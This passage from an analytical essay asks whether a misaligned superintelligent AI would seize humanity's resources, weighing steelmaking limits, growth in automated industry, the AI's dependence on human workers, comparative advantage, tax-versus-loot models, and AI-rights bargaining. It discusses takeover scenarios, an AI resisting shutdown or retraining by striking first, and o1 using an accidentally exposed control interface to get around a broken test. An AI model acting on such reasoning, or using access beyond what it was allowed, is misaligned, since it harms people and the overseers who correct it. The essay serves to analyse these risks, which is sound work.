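Critics replied that bhauth considers the problems one at a time, while a good design might avoid several at once. One critic suggested using engineered organisms to consume the biosphere and multiply, and diamond-like machinery to make only the products that biology can't. *E. coli* bacteria can already double in number in 20 minutes when they have plenty of nutrients.

Readers of Soares's post had a similar argument about engineered plants. One thought the plants would take decades or centuries to do irreparable harm, because mountains, bad weather, pests, and people with herbicides and napalm would slow them down. Another replied that an AI could scatter the seeds from a plane or send them by airmail.

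bhauth's chemistry is a serious objection to the fastest scenarios, in which machines take everything apart within hours. It is weaker against engineered life, which would not have to outperform existing organisms in every respect, and it does not apply to ordinary industry at all. bhauth adds that if a solution existed, a chemist with the right knowledge would at least be able to see how it might work. That is less convincing, because a superintelligence might find designs that no chemist has thought of.

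If bhauth is right, an AI would probably never find the iron in human bodies worth collecting, and might not bother with their carbon either. But bhauth accepts that a superintelligent AI could plausibly take over societies or kill most of humanity without any such machines.

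## Does efficient manufacturing leave an AI anything to gain?

An AI could gain much more by making more paperclips than by making each one more efficiently. Steelmakers use about 2.4 times the minimum energy that physics allows, so even a perfect process would make only about 2.4 times as much steel with the same energy. Steelmakers produce only as much as people will buy, but an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would not need buyers. The strongest version of the resource objection is that the AI would still need workers, and killing people would leave it without any. That objection holds for as long as machines cannot run all of industry by themselves.

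### How close is steelmaking to its physical limit?

Good evidence supports the claim that industry is already efficient. Steelmakers now use 21 gigajoules of energy per tonne, down from about 50 in the 1960s, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*.

In *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000) calculated the least energy needed to make liquid iron. A process that lost no heat would need 8.62 gigajoules per tonne to turn pure iron oxide at room temperature into pure liquid iron. The steel industry has cut its energy use by 58 per cent since the 1960s, and another 58 per cent cut would bring it roughly to this limit.

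Most of the minimum energy goes into separating iron from oxygen. Melting pure scrap, which has no oxygen to remove, takes only 1,274 megajoules per tonne, so the separation must account for roughly 7,300. An AI might find a way to skip the melting, but it could avoid the separation only by using scrap, which somebody has already used that energy to produce from ore.

The comparison is rough, because worldsteel's average covers steel made from scrap as well as ore. Fruehan and colleagues also compared the energy used in individual steps with the theoretical minimum. Blast furnaces used 13 to 14 gigajoules per tonne of molten iron against a minimum of 9.8, so a perfect one would save at most 30 per cent. Rolling steel into sheets took at least 50 times the minimum, but used so little energy that there was little to save.

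Making the steel for a one-gram paperclip takes about 21 kilojoules on average, and the minimum from ore is 8.6. A perfect process would save about 12 kilojoules per clip. If heat costs one cent per kilowatt-hour, that saving is worth about 0.003 cents, while the steel costs about 0.05 cents. An AI with a fixed supply of energy could make 2.4 times as many paperclips with a perfect process, but it could make this improvement only once.

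The limit applies to each tonne of steel, so an AI could get around it by making smaller paperclips. A clip with a tenth of the length, width and thickness would need a thousandth of the steel. Whether it still counted as a paperclip would depend on the AI's goal. The molecular squiggles that Yudkowsky had in mind would be far smaller, and an AI whose goal was to make objects like those could improve greatly on today's paperclips without improving how steel is made.

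### Why are there not more paperclips?

Steelworks could have produced 2,445 million tonnes in 2025, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, but produced only about 1,849 million. Demand had fallen for four years in a row, and the OECD expects it to grow by only about 0.9 per cent a year until 2030. The unused capacity, nearly 600 million tonnes, could have supplied the steel for about 73,000 paperclips for every person on Earth, but no company would make that many because nobody would buy them.

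A paperclip maximiser would still want the extra steel. At the Chinese price of $467 a tonne, it would cost around $280 billion a year. Steelmakers would gladly sell it, and nobody would need to die. But this would raise the world's steel output by only a third, and going much further would require more steelworks.

The AI would gain much more from building more steelworks than from improving them. If it doubled the number of mines, power stations and steelworks twice, without improving any of them, it would multiply output by four, compared with 2.4 from a perfect process. Ten doublings would multiply output by 1,024. If each doubling took a year, perfecting the process would raise output by as much as about 15 months of growth.

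Growth like this would also change which resources were scarce. If steel output doubled every year from its 2025 level and all of it came from ore, steelworks would use up today's iron reserves in the sixth year. In the eighth year, they would exhaust the known and estimated resources that Tuck lists, and would then have to turn to ordinary rock.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts about how fast automated industry could grow, asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Someone replied that a person who built automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling them whether or not the native animals wanted the products. The first reader objected that he meant a world in which humans stay in control. He has a point, since an economy that serves people has no obvious reason to make endless steel, although others suggested that an arms race might provide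 one. But an AI that had taken control could keep building factories regardless of what people wanted to buy.

### Would killing people be suicide for the AI?

An AI can't simply order a thousand times as many factories, because people build and run them. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that an AI that killed all humans would also destroy itself. AI systems need electricity, and people operate the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key suppliers at each step, and much of the knowledge it depends on is in engineers' heads.

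The blogger apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, uses this to argue that even a paperclip maximiser should help humanity thrive. The AI has to survive to make paperclips, so it has to know what it depends on. It would list its data centres, then the power stations and the factories that make fans and memory chips, then the suppliers of those factories, and so on down to a cobalt mine in the Congo. It would never finish the list or be sure that it was right.

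The AI could try to replace all these people with robots, but apxhard thinks that doing so all at once would be insane from the AI's own point of view, since it would stake everything on a plan it couldn't test. People might also fight back before it had finished. apxhard considers their unpredictability a reason not to provoke them, since an AI that can't find a way to keep people content has no grounds for expecting to beat them in a war.

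This argument is much better than the one about the price of iron. It works even if the AI doesn't care about people, and it gets stronger the more the AI cares about its goal. It also explains why an AI with a use for human atoms might leave them alone for years.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI would replace all human workers at once. Companies already replace workers a few at a time and test each machine before relying on it. An AI could let them continue and learn from every failure. It could even test a self-contained group of mines, power stations and factories by stopping all human deliveries to it, while the rest of the economy kept running as a backup. Caution would then be a reason to automate gradually, as apxhard recommends for other changes, but not to depend on people permanently.

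### How fast could automated industry grow?

In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence: a self-sufficient AI population. This would be a set of AI systems, with all the robots, factories and power stations they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She argues that AI systems would have to reach this point before they killed the last person, or they would die too.

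There are several recent estimates of how quickly industry could expand once AI could do human work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its estimate on what robots could earn. It puts the price of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000 and calculates that a capable one would yield 200 per cent a year, so it would pay for itself in under six months. If the owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots could double within months.

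That calculation uses current wages and prices, and large numbers of robots would change both. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by counting what industries physically need from one another. He uses US government tables for 2017, which record, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. With figures for how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, one can calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers but otherwise leaves technology unchanged.

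He finds that such an economy could double about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would not have this staffing problem.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. A growth rate of g per year gives a doubling time of about 0.69/g years. If robots are $30,000 each and factories run their current hours, g is 0.56 and the doubling time is 1.2 years. The table gives other cases.

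| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Robots, paid for by their own earnings | Months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, all output reinvested | Automated industry | 1.2 years |
| The same, with robots and computing needs ten times as costly | Automated industry | 2.1 years |
| With construction delays, costlier mining and energy, some consumption, and factories running day and night | Automated industry | 2.2 years |
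| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starting from today's economy | Energy output | 2.4 to 4.3 years at first, then faster |

The last row matters most for the dependence argument. An economy built for rapid growth would consist largely of construction, machinery and metals, while today's has far more shops, hospitals and houses. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy output expands more slowly than the other essential sectors during this change. In its model, if factories run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

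A simpler model in the same series shows why a lack of investment would not hold this up for long. Suppose investors put a fixed share f of national income into automated factories, which also reinvest everything they produce. If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of equipment, the automated factories match the output of the old economy after a time

T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/f)

Investing 13 per cent of national income gives about five years, and investing 0.1 per cent gives about twelve. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth adds only seven years because f is inside the logarithm.

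Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked at the factories and parts needed to build robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Output was doubling every six months, but from such a small base that Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, and current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

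Denain and Rivière then supposed that robots became good enough to set off a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. Ten million robots working day and night would do as much work as about 44 million people, if they were as capable as people and rarely broke down. The estimate assumes that human engineers and managers would run the expansion, and it leaves out any help from the robots.

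Chips might be a tighter constraint. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chipmaking could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. The author replied that chips account for only a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, but admitted he had not investigated them in detail. This gap is serious for an AI, because a chip shortage that barely slowed steel production could still stop the AI from replacing its hardware.

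### Could dependence last for decades?

All these growth estimates assume that AI can already do the work, which is the assumption people disagree about most. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when that will be true. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

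Six years earlier, Lee had written about small delivery robots that seemed to work well and looked about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't spread. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands, and he is at least as worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless for most jobs. Cotra thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies, so better AI would make existing machines much more useful.

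*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) accounts for wear by dividing the rate at which robots produce new robots by the rate at which old ones drop out of use. The population sustains its own growth only while this ratio is above one. If Lee's robots lasted only a week and nobody could repair them, each would have to add more than 52 new robots a year. The ratio can also rise as robots become more numerous and help one another with production, so a population too small to sustain itself could pass the threshold once people had built enough robots.

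Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

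Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with people doing the rest. Binder argues that such gaps would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold without more workers, because everyone who had been doing the other 19 tasks could switch to that one. This is a good answer to doubts about rapid economic growth, but not to the dependence argument, because an AI that needs people for one essential task in 20 still has to keep some of them alive.

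Permanent protection would require a task that machines could never take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models automation under limited and unlimited computing power. If computing power is limited, people can remain necessary because some essential physical tasks take a lot of it to automate. If it grows without limit, people remain necessary in the model only if no finite amount of computing power could automate at least one of those tasks. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect cables. These jobs are awkward, but they don't look impossible for a machine.

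An AI's dependence on people therefore looks temporary, though Lee could be right that it will last for decades. It could also end without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. bhauth's objections to diamond-like machines would apply less to these. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution.

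### What could an AI do while it still needed people?

As long as an AI needs human workers, and knows it, killing everyone would undermine its own goals. This protects people, but mainly against extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and many have treated them terribly. An AI could pay people or force them to work, whichever served it better.

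Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Even 80 million would be only about one per cent of humanity. The true number is probably larger, since those workers need food, housing and doctors, and the interviewer in the debate doubted that anyone could separate the chip and energy industries from the rest of the economy. Even so, an AI could let a large part of humanity die without losing its power supply.

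The argument also assumes that the AI plans well and has a future to protect. An AI that misjudged how much it could automate might kill people it needed. If an AI's developers were about to shut it down, it would have much less to lose from a reckless gamble.

An AI that depends on people also has a reason to reduce that dependence, and companies would do much of this work for it. Binder points out that governments have had to take some notice of their citizens because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, while rulers who get their revenue from oil can ignore their people. He fears that full automation could make every state like that. An AI that controlled an automated economy would be in the same position as those rulers.

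People could lose most of their leverage well before the last job disappeared. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He believes this would take far more than a thousand workers, and he hopes people would refuse. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems still need. Once that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, an AI might manage with a small group of willing or coerced people.

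## Would trading with people pay better than robbing them?

An AI that could run every factory by itself might still gain by trading with people, because of comparative advantage. But that principle only compares trading with not dealing with people, and a powerful AI could also take what they own. Trade protects people only while what they produce is worth more to the AI than its own best use of their land, energy and materials. The resources an AI would lose by fighting give it another reason to bargain, but that reason weakens as the AI becomes able to win with fewer losses.

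### Two countries making hotdogs

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 26 hours (30 hotdogs, 30 buns) | 50 hours (30 hotdogs, 30 buns) |
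| With trade | 25 hours (15 hotdogs, 60 buns) | 45 hours (45 hotdogs) |

In the second case, Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and both countries end up with what they wanted for less work.

This works because of opportunity cost. In the time Freedonia takes to make a hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hotdog, so its hotdogs have a lower opportunity cost, even though they take longer to make. Both countries benefit from trading at any rate between those two figures, and the example uses two buns per hotdog.

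Trade saves Freedonia time however superior its workers are, but the saving can become too small for Freedonia to care about. If its workers became a thousand times faster at both tasks, making a hotdog would still take them as long as making two and a quarter buns, and buying from Sylvania would still save them time. But they would save less than four seconds instead of an hour.

### What if Freedonia could take the wheat fields?

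Yudkowsky objects that the calculation assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". In it, Sylvania's workers continue to exist whatever happens, and it doesn't account for what they eat or who else could use that food.

Suppose every hour of work takes one loaf of bread, and Freedonia could seize Sylvania's wheat fields and use them to feed extra workers of its own. The bread that supported 50 hours of work in Sylvania would then support 50 hours in Freedonia, enough to make nearly 58 more hotdogs with buns. Conquest would therefore gain Freedonia 50 hours of work, minus whatever it lost in the fighting, while trading saves it one hour.

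For an AI, the condition for trade to protect people is

P > A

where P is the most the AI can get from people by keeping them alive and working, after subtracting what it gives them in return, and A is what it could get by using their resources itself. Comparative advantage shows that P can be above zero. It says nothing about A. Soares's remark that an AI could rearrange people's atoms into better trading partners is an extreme case of A exceeding P.

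Yudkowsky makes the same point with an Oreo. The billionaire Bernard Arnault would buy one for $77 only if it were worth that much to him and he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people who hope to trade with a superintelligence for their sunlight would have to use it to make something that the AI couldn't make with fewer resources.

A rough calculation shows how much people might have to produce for trading with them to pay better than taking their land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but growing its food takes far more sunlight than that. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area and converting a fifth of the sunlight would supply about 70 kilowatts on average, 700 times what the body uses. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for about $85 a day, before subtracting the cost of the panels. World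 economic output is only about $40 a day per person.

An AI would not necessarily profit from paving over farmland today. So much new electricity would be worth far less than five cents per kilowatt-hour unless the AI also had machines to use it, and building those would take time. But trade would stop protecting people if their work became worth less than the alternative use of the land that feeds them, even if that work was still useful.

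### Horses and Native Americans

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) pairs its title question with a short history of the draft horse. As tractors spread, farmers needed fewer horses and sold many for slaughter, and several breeds declined.

Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after tractors arrived, but their work no longer paid for their keep. Replacing horses with tractors should have made hay cheaper, but a horse also needs a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about people. Comparative advantage would give them something useful to do, but it wouldn't guarantee that their work paid enough to live on.

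After the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that human work would keep its value, many readers asked about horses, whose work engines had taken over. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok replied that people differ from horses in three ways. Engines could replace horses completely, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. People can also use technology and capital to become more productive, which horses can't. Finally, people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

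His three reasons are better suited to predicting wages than a hostile AI's behavior. Nobody would own an AI that had taken control. Better tools would raise the value of human work, but the AI could use the same tools and might get more out of them. The most useful reason is that AI is an imperfect substitute, which could keep P high for a long time, but P would still have to exceed A.

Unlike horses, people own property. They could sell it to an AI, but it also makes their position worse than that of horses, because the AI could gain by taking it. Farmers had nothing to gain from robbing horses, which owned nothing. Yudkowsky's other example is the European conquest of the Americas. Comparative advantage didn't make it more profitable for Europeans to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of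 the people living on it.

A reader of the LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggested that people still keep horses because the animals' past usefulness shaped human values, and people now enjoy riding. An indifferent AI would have no such fondness for people.

### Is the AI short of chips or short of energy?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the best economic case for lasting trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty.

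Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so chips or electricity are more likely to limit it. Salib and Goldstein show that the case for trade depends heavily on which of these is scarce. People need energy to live, so if the AI is short of energy and uses less than people do for every task, hiring them wastes energy. It would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But people don't need AI chips to live. An AI that was short of chips and wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use every chip to search for primes. It could pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

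Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) also relies on computing power being scarce. It predicts that this scarcity will push machines to specialise and leave people the work that needs judgment and physical presence. This is plausible for ordinary job markets over the next few years.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips rather than energy. But it is hard to see why chips would stay scarce while energy was plentiful, since the AI would build more chip factories, which need land, materials and power. The shortage protects people only while the AI cannot readily turn those resources into chips. That could take years, because chipmaking may be among the hardest industries to automate, but the shortage would not be permanent.

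Salib and Goldstein accept that human comparative advantage "is not guaranteed", and that if human labour lost its value to AIs, trade could protect people only until the AIs had bought the resources they wanted.

### Would a superintelligence rather tax people than rob them?

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc, places no value on human welfare, and is strong enough to take whatever it likes. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it.

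In the starting case, governments can still punish theft, and will if they would lose more by tolerating it than by punishing it. An AI that expects a harsh enough punishment will buy the zinc instead. Thompson then considers three harder cases without this protection.

**Rival AIs.** Several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between them, taking some of their capacity to produce zinc. An AI that steals everything gets a large haul, S, in the first year. People then leave, and it gets only a small amount, s, in each later year. If it takes just enough that people stay, it gets a middling amount, T, every year. Let δ be the value the AI places on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now, so that a patient AI has a δ close to one. It does better by holding back if

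δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

People lose part of their zinc every year, which is worse for them than fair trade but much better than losing everything.

The threat to leave works only if the AI wants the people to stay. If it mainly wants the ore or the land above it, which they can't take with them, their departure means it doesn't have to evict them. Another ruler would also need a reason to let them in.

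Under a single ruler, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure dictator has an "encompassing interest" in the country. The dictator can take more when people produce more, and so taxes them instead of looting.

To see how much such a ruler would take, suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year if they could keep it all, and their output falls in proportion to the share the AI takes. If the AI takes a share t, it gets 100 × t × (1 − t) tonnes.

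| Share taken | People produce | AI gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 81 tonnes |
| 30% | 70 tonnes | 21 tonnes | 49 tonnes |
| 50% | 50 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| 70% | 30 tonnes | 21 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 1 tonne |

The best tax rate for the AI is 50 per cent. At that rate, people work half as much as they would if they were free and keep a quarter of what they would have had. If the AI seized all 50 tonnes at the end of one year and people then stopped producing, S would be 50, T would be 25 and s would be zero. The AI would prefer taxing as long as it valued next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

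Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make them more inclined to loot. He also thinks a ruler might commit itself to a fixed tax so that people would dare to produce more. By the same reasoning, an AI that kept people as slaves would feed, educate and care for them if this increased what they produced.

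All of this depends on s being smaller than T, meaning that the AI gets less zinc once it has ruined its human producers. If machines working the same mines could deliver 30 tonnes a year, net of the resources they use, then s would be 30 and the AI would do better by getting rid of the people, however patient it is. The earlier condition P > A fails in this case, because P is 25 and A is 30.

Patience can even work against people, because Thompson's patient ruler is the one most likely to build machines to replace them. Suppose building the machines takes 100 tonnes of zinc, and replacing people then gains the AI 5 tonnes a year. The AI would need 20 years to recover the zinc. It wouldn't build the machines if it discounted the future by 10 per cent a year, but it would if it discounted the future by less than 5 per cent.

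Human output might stay valuable because, as Thompson argues in a footnote, a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc, such as designing nanomachines. But this is the argument from comparative advantage, so it has the limits that Salib and Goldstein describe.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in their future. It will steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to trade on credit, paying in advance and waiting for people to produce it. Thompson borrowed the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

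The AI pays if it is patient enough to prefer a delayed purchase to ignoring people. If the purchase is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 8, it must value a later delivery at no less than 80 per cent of an immediate one. People then do as well as they would in fair trade. If the AI is less patient, it leaves them alone in poverty. Thompson says human welfare gets worse with each case, but by his own payoffs a patient AI treats people better here than a taxing ruler would.

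People who refuse to work can withhold only what they haven't yet produced, not ore or sunlight, which are there whether or not anyone works. In Thompson's model, the AI can steal zinc that people have produced but never takes the mine. If it could run the mine itself, a strike would give it no reason to pay anyone.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests people might bribe it to stop. But they would have to offer something the AI valued and couldn't take, and an AI as strong as the one in his models could take most things.

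He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape from it, and that the AI is short-sighted. The first two conditions could easily hold for a superintelligence. The third isn't needed if the AI can use people's resources better than they can.

### Does the cost of war favour a bargain?

The condition P > A leaves out the cost of taking things by force. A war uses up weapons and energy, destroys some of what the winner hoped to gain, and might be lost. If K is the total expected cost to the AI, bargaining beats robbery when

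P > A − K

so people could be somewhat less productive than machines and still be worth leaving alone.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that destroys 20 per cent of everything, so each side can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 per cent is better for both.

The range of bargains that both sides would accept shifts in the AI's favour as it gets stronger. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning the same war, it could expect 79.2 per cent from fighting, and people could expect 0.8 per cent. Both sides would prefer peace if people kept anything between 0.8 and 20.8 per cent. But if the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy only a thousandth of everything, it would concede at most a thousandth. Some bargain exists as long as war destroys anything,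 but it could leave people with very little.

Salib and Goldstein think that people and AIs would nevertheless end up fighting under present law. AI companies own their systems and may delete them at will. A company will want to replace an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the AI will want to prevent this. The following payoffs illustrate their position:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
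|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An "attack" by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

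A treaty not to fight wouldn't solve the problem, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. A simple right not to be switched off wouldn't solve it either, because it would stop people from replacing the AI when they wanted to, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right eventually.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so both have a reason to keep the peace.

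They ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only for a very patient AI. If each deal counted for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them would be worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount would have to be below 0.06 per cent per deal. This may not be a serious problem, since an AI could make thousands of deals a day.

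A bigger problem is that the payoff from attacking is fixed at 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing. But an AI that seized the world's mines and power stations could keep building more, so its gains would grow too. Working out which option yields more would again mean comparing what people could supply with what the AI could produce using the same resources.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings support this idea, but they involve groups that could not replace each other with cheaper machines.

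### Can a promise survive a shift in power?

The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1995 paper, summarised in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, that states may fight even when both sides would prefer a bargain, because they may hide or exaggerate their strength or be unable to commit themselves to an agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies both explanations to AI and expects both problems to be especially severe.

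Nobody can measure an AI's abilities reliably or read its intentions from its internal workings. Suppose people and the AI each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of everything and leave the rest to the winner. Each would expect to get, on average, 56 per cent of the original total by fighting, and no peaceful split could give both that much.

Even if both sides know exactly how strong they are, a deal can fail because one side may break its promise once it grows stronger. Suppose people and the AI are evenly matched today and agree to share everything equally. A few years later, the AI is strong enough to win 95 per cent of the time, in a war that would destroy only 5 per cent of what there is to share. It could then expect about 90 per cent from fighting, so people could keep at most about 10 per cent by bargaining. If people foresee this,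 fighting now, with an expected 40 per cent, looks better than waiting. The AI can foresee that too, so it has a reason to strike first. Historians call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

Salib and Goldstein believe that contracts can keep humans and AIs from attacking each other, because trade makes both sides richer. This works only if both sides expect future trade to be worth more than anything they could gain by force, and a rapid rise in the AI's power could change that expectation. Contracts could even speed up that rise, since an AI that can own property can buy computing power, weapons or influence.

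To guard against this danger, they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also punish attempts to gain power much more severely than the immediate harm would justify. They suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would raise K, the AI's losses from war, even if people didn't win. Goldstein's own paper recommends measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they improve, making AIs more like humans and letting them take part in democratic politics.

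Salib and Goldstein argue that rights are still worth the risk, because without them a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway. This holds in their model because of the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. Even with rights, their model has two stable outcomes: both sides trade, or both attack because each expects the other to. They want to grant rights early so that AIs have reason to expect cooperation.

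A fine deters an AI only while a court can collect it, and a threat to destroy chips works only while the AI can't prevent it or easily replace them. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their proposal to AIs that could still lose a war or suffer badly in one. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI that people consider for rights is already too strong for that.

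## Would an AI want resources without limit?

An AI would want unlimited resources only if it had an unbounded goal, meaning a goal it could always achieve a little better with more resources. The paperclip maximiser has such a goal by definition, and anyone who says that an AI would "just use all" the atoms within reach is assuming one too. Real AI systems might not have unbounded goals. Training them on hard problems could produce such goals, but the broader arguments that almost any intelligent agent would seek resources have serious gaps, and today's language models seldom seize resources in tests.

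### Three goals for a paperclip machine

Three hypothetical AIs have different goals. The quota AI makes paperclips until its counter reaches a million, then stops. The maximiser makes as many as possible. The certainty-seeker wants to be as sure as possible that a million paperclips exist. A million one-gram paperclips take only a tonne of steel.

| AI | What another tonne of steel is worth after the first million clips | Does it stop? |
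|---|---|---|
| Quota AI | Nothing | Yes |
| Maximiser | Another million clips | No |
| Certainty-seeker | A slightly smaller chance of being wrong | Only if effort counts as a cost |

Even an AI that wants a fixed number of paperclips might keep seeking resources to be sure it has made enough. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* recounts this argument, which Bostrom made in 2014. A machine that reasons with probabilities can never quite rule out that it has miscounted, so it might make spare clips or build ever more computers to check its total.

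Suppose that after one count the AI estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, and that each recount cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. The first recount raises its confidence by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so an AI that cared about nothing else would keep recounting forever. If it lost 0.000001 on the same scale for each recount, it would stop after three. A tiny penalty for effort is therefore enough to make this goal bounded. A ceiling on the score is not enough, because the AI's confidence is already capped at 100 per cent.

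The two AIs that never stop would behave differently if resources were dangerous to get. Suppose each has its million clips and could attempt a takeover, with a one-in-a-million chance of getting 10²⁰ clips and otherwise losing everything. If the maximiser values clips in proportion to their number, it would make the attempt, because it expects 10¹⁴ clips on average. The certainty-seeker would not, because it is already nearly certain of success and the attempt would almost certainly leave it with nothing. It would leave people alone until it thought they threatened its clips more than a fight with them would.

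An order for "a million paperclips" leaves unclear whether the AI should stop when its counter reaches a million or when it is sure that a million exist. Developers who wanted the first kind of AI could get the second by mistake.

### Does training produce AIs that never give up?

Yudkowsky argues that companies will unintentionally create AIs with unbounded goals by training them to solve hard problems. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. When the program failed to start, o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

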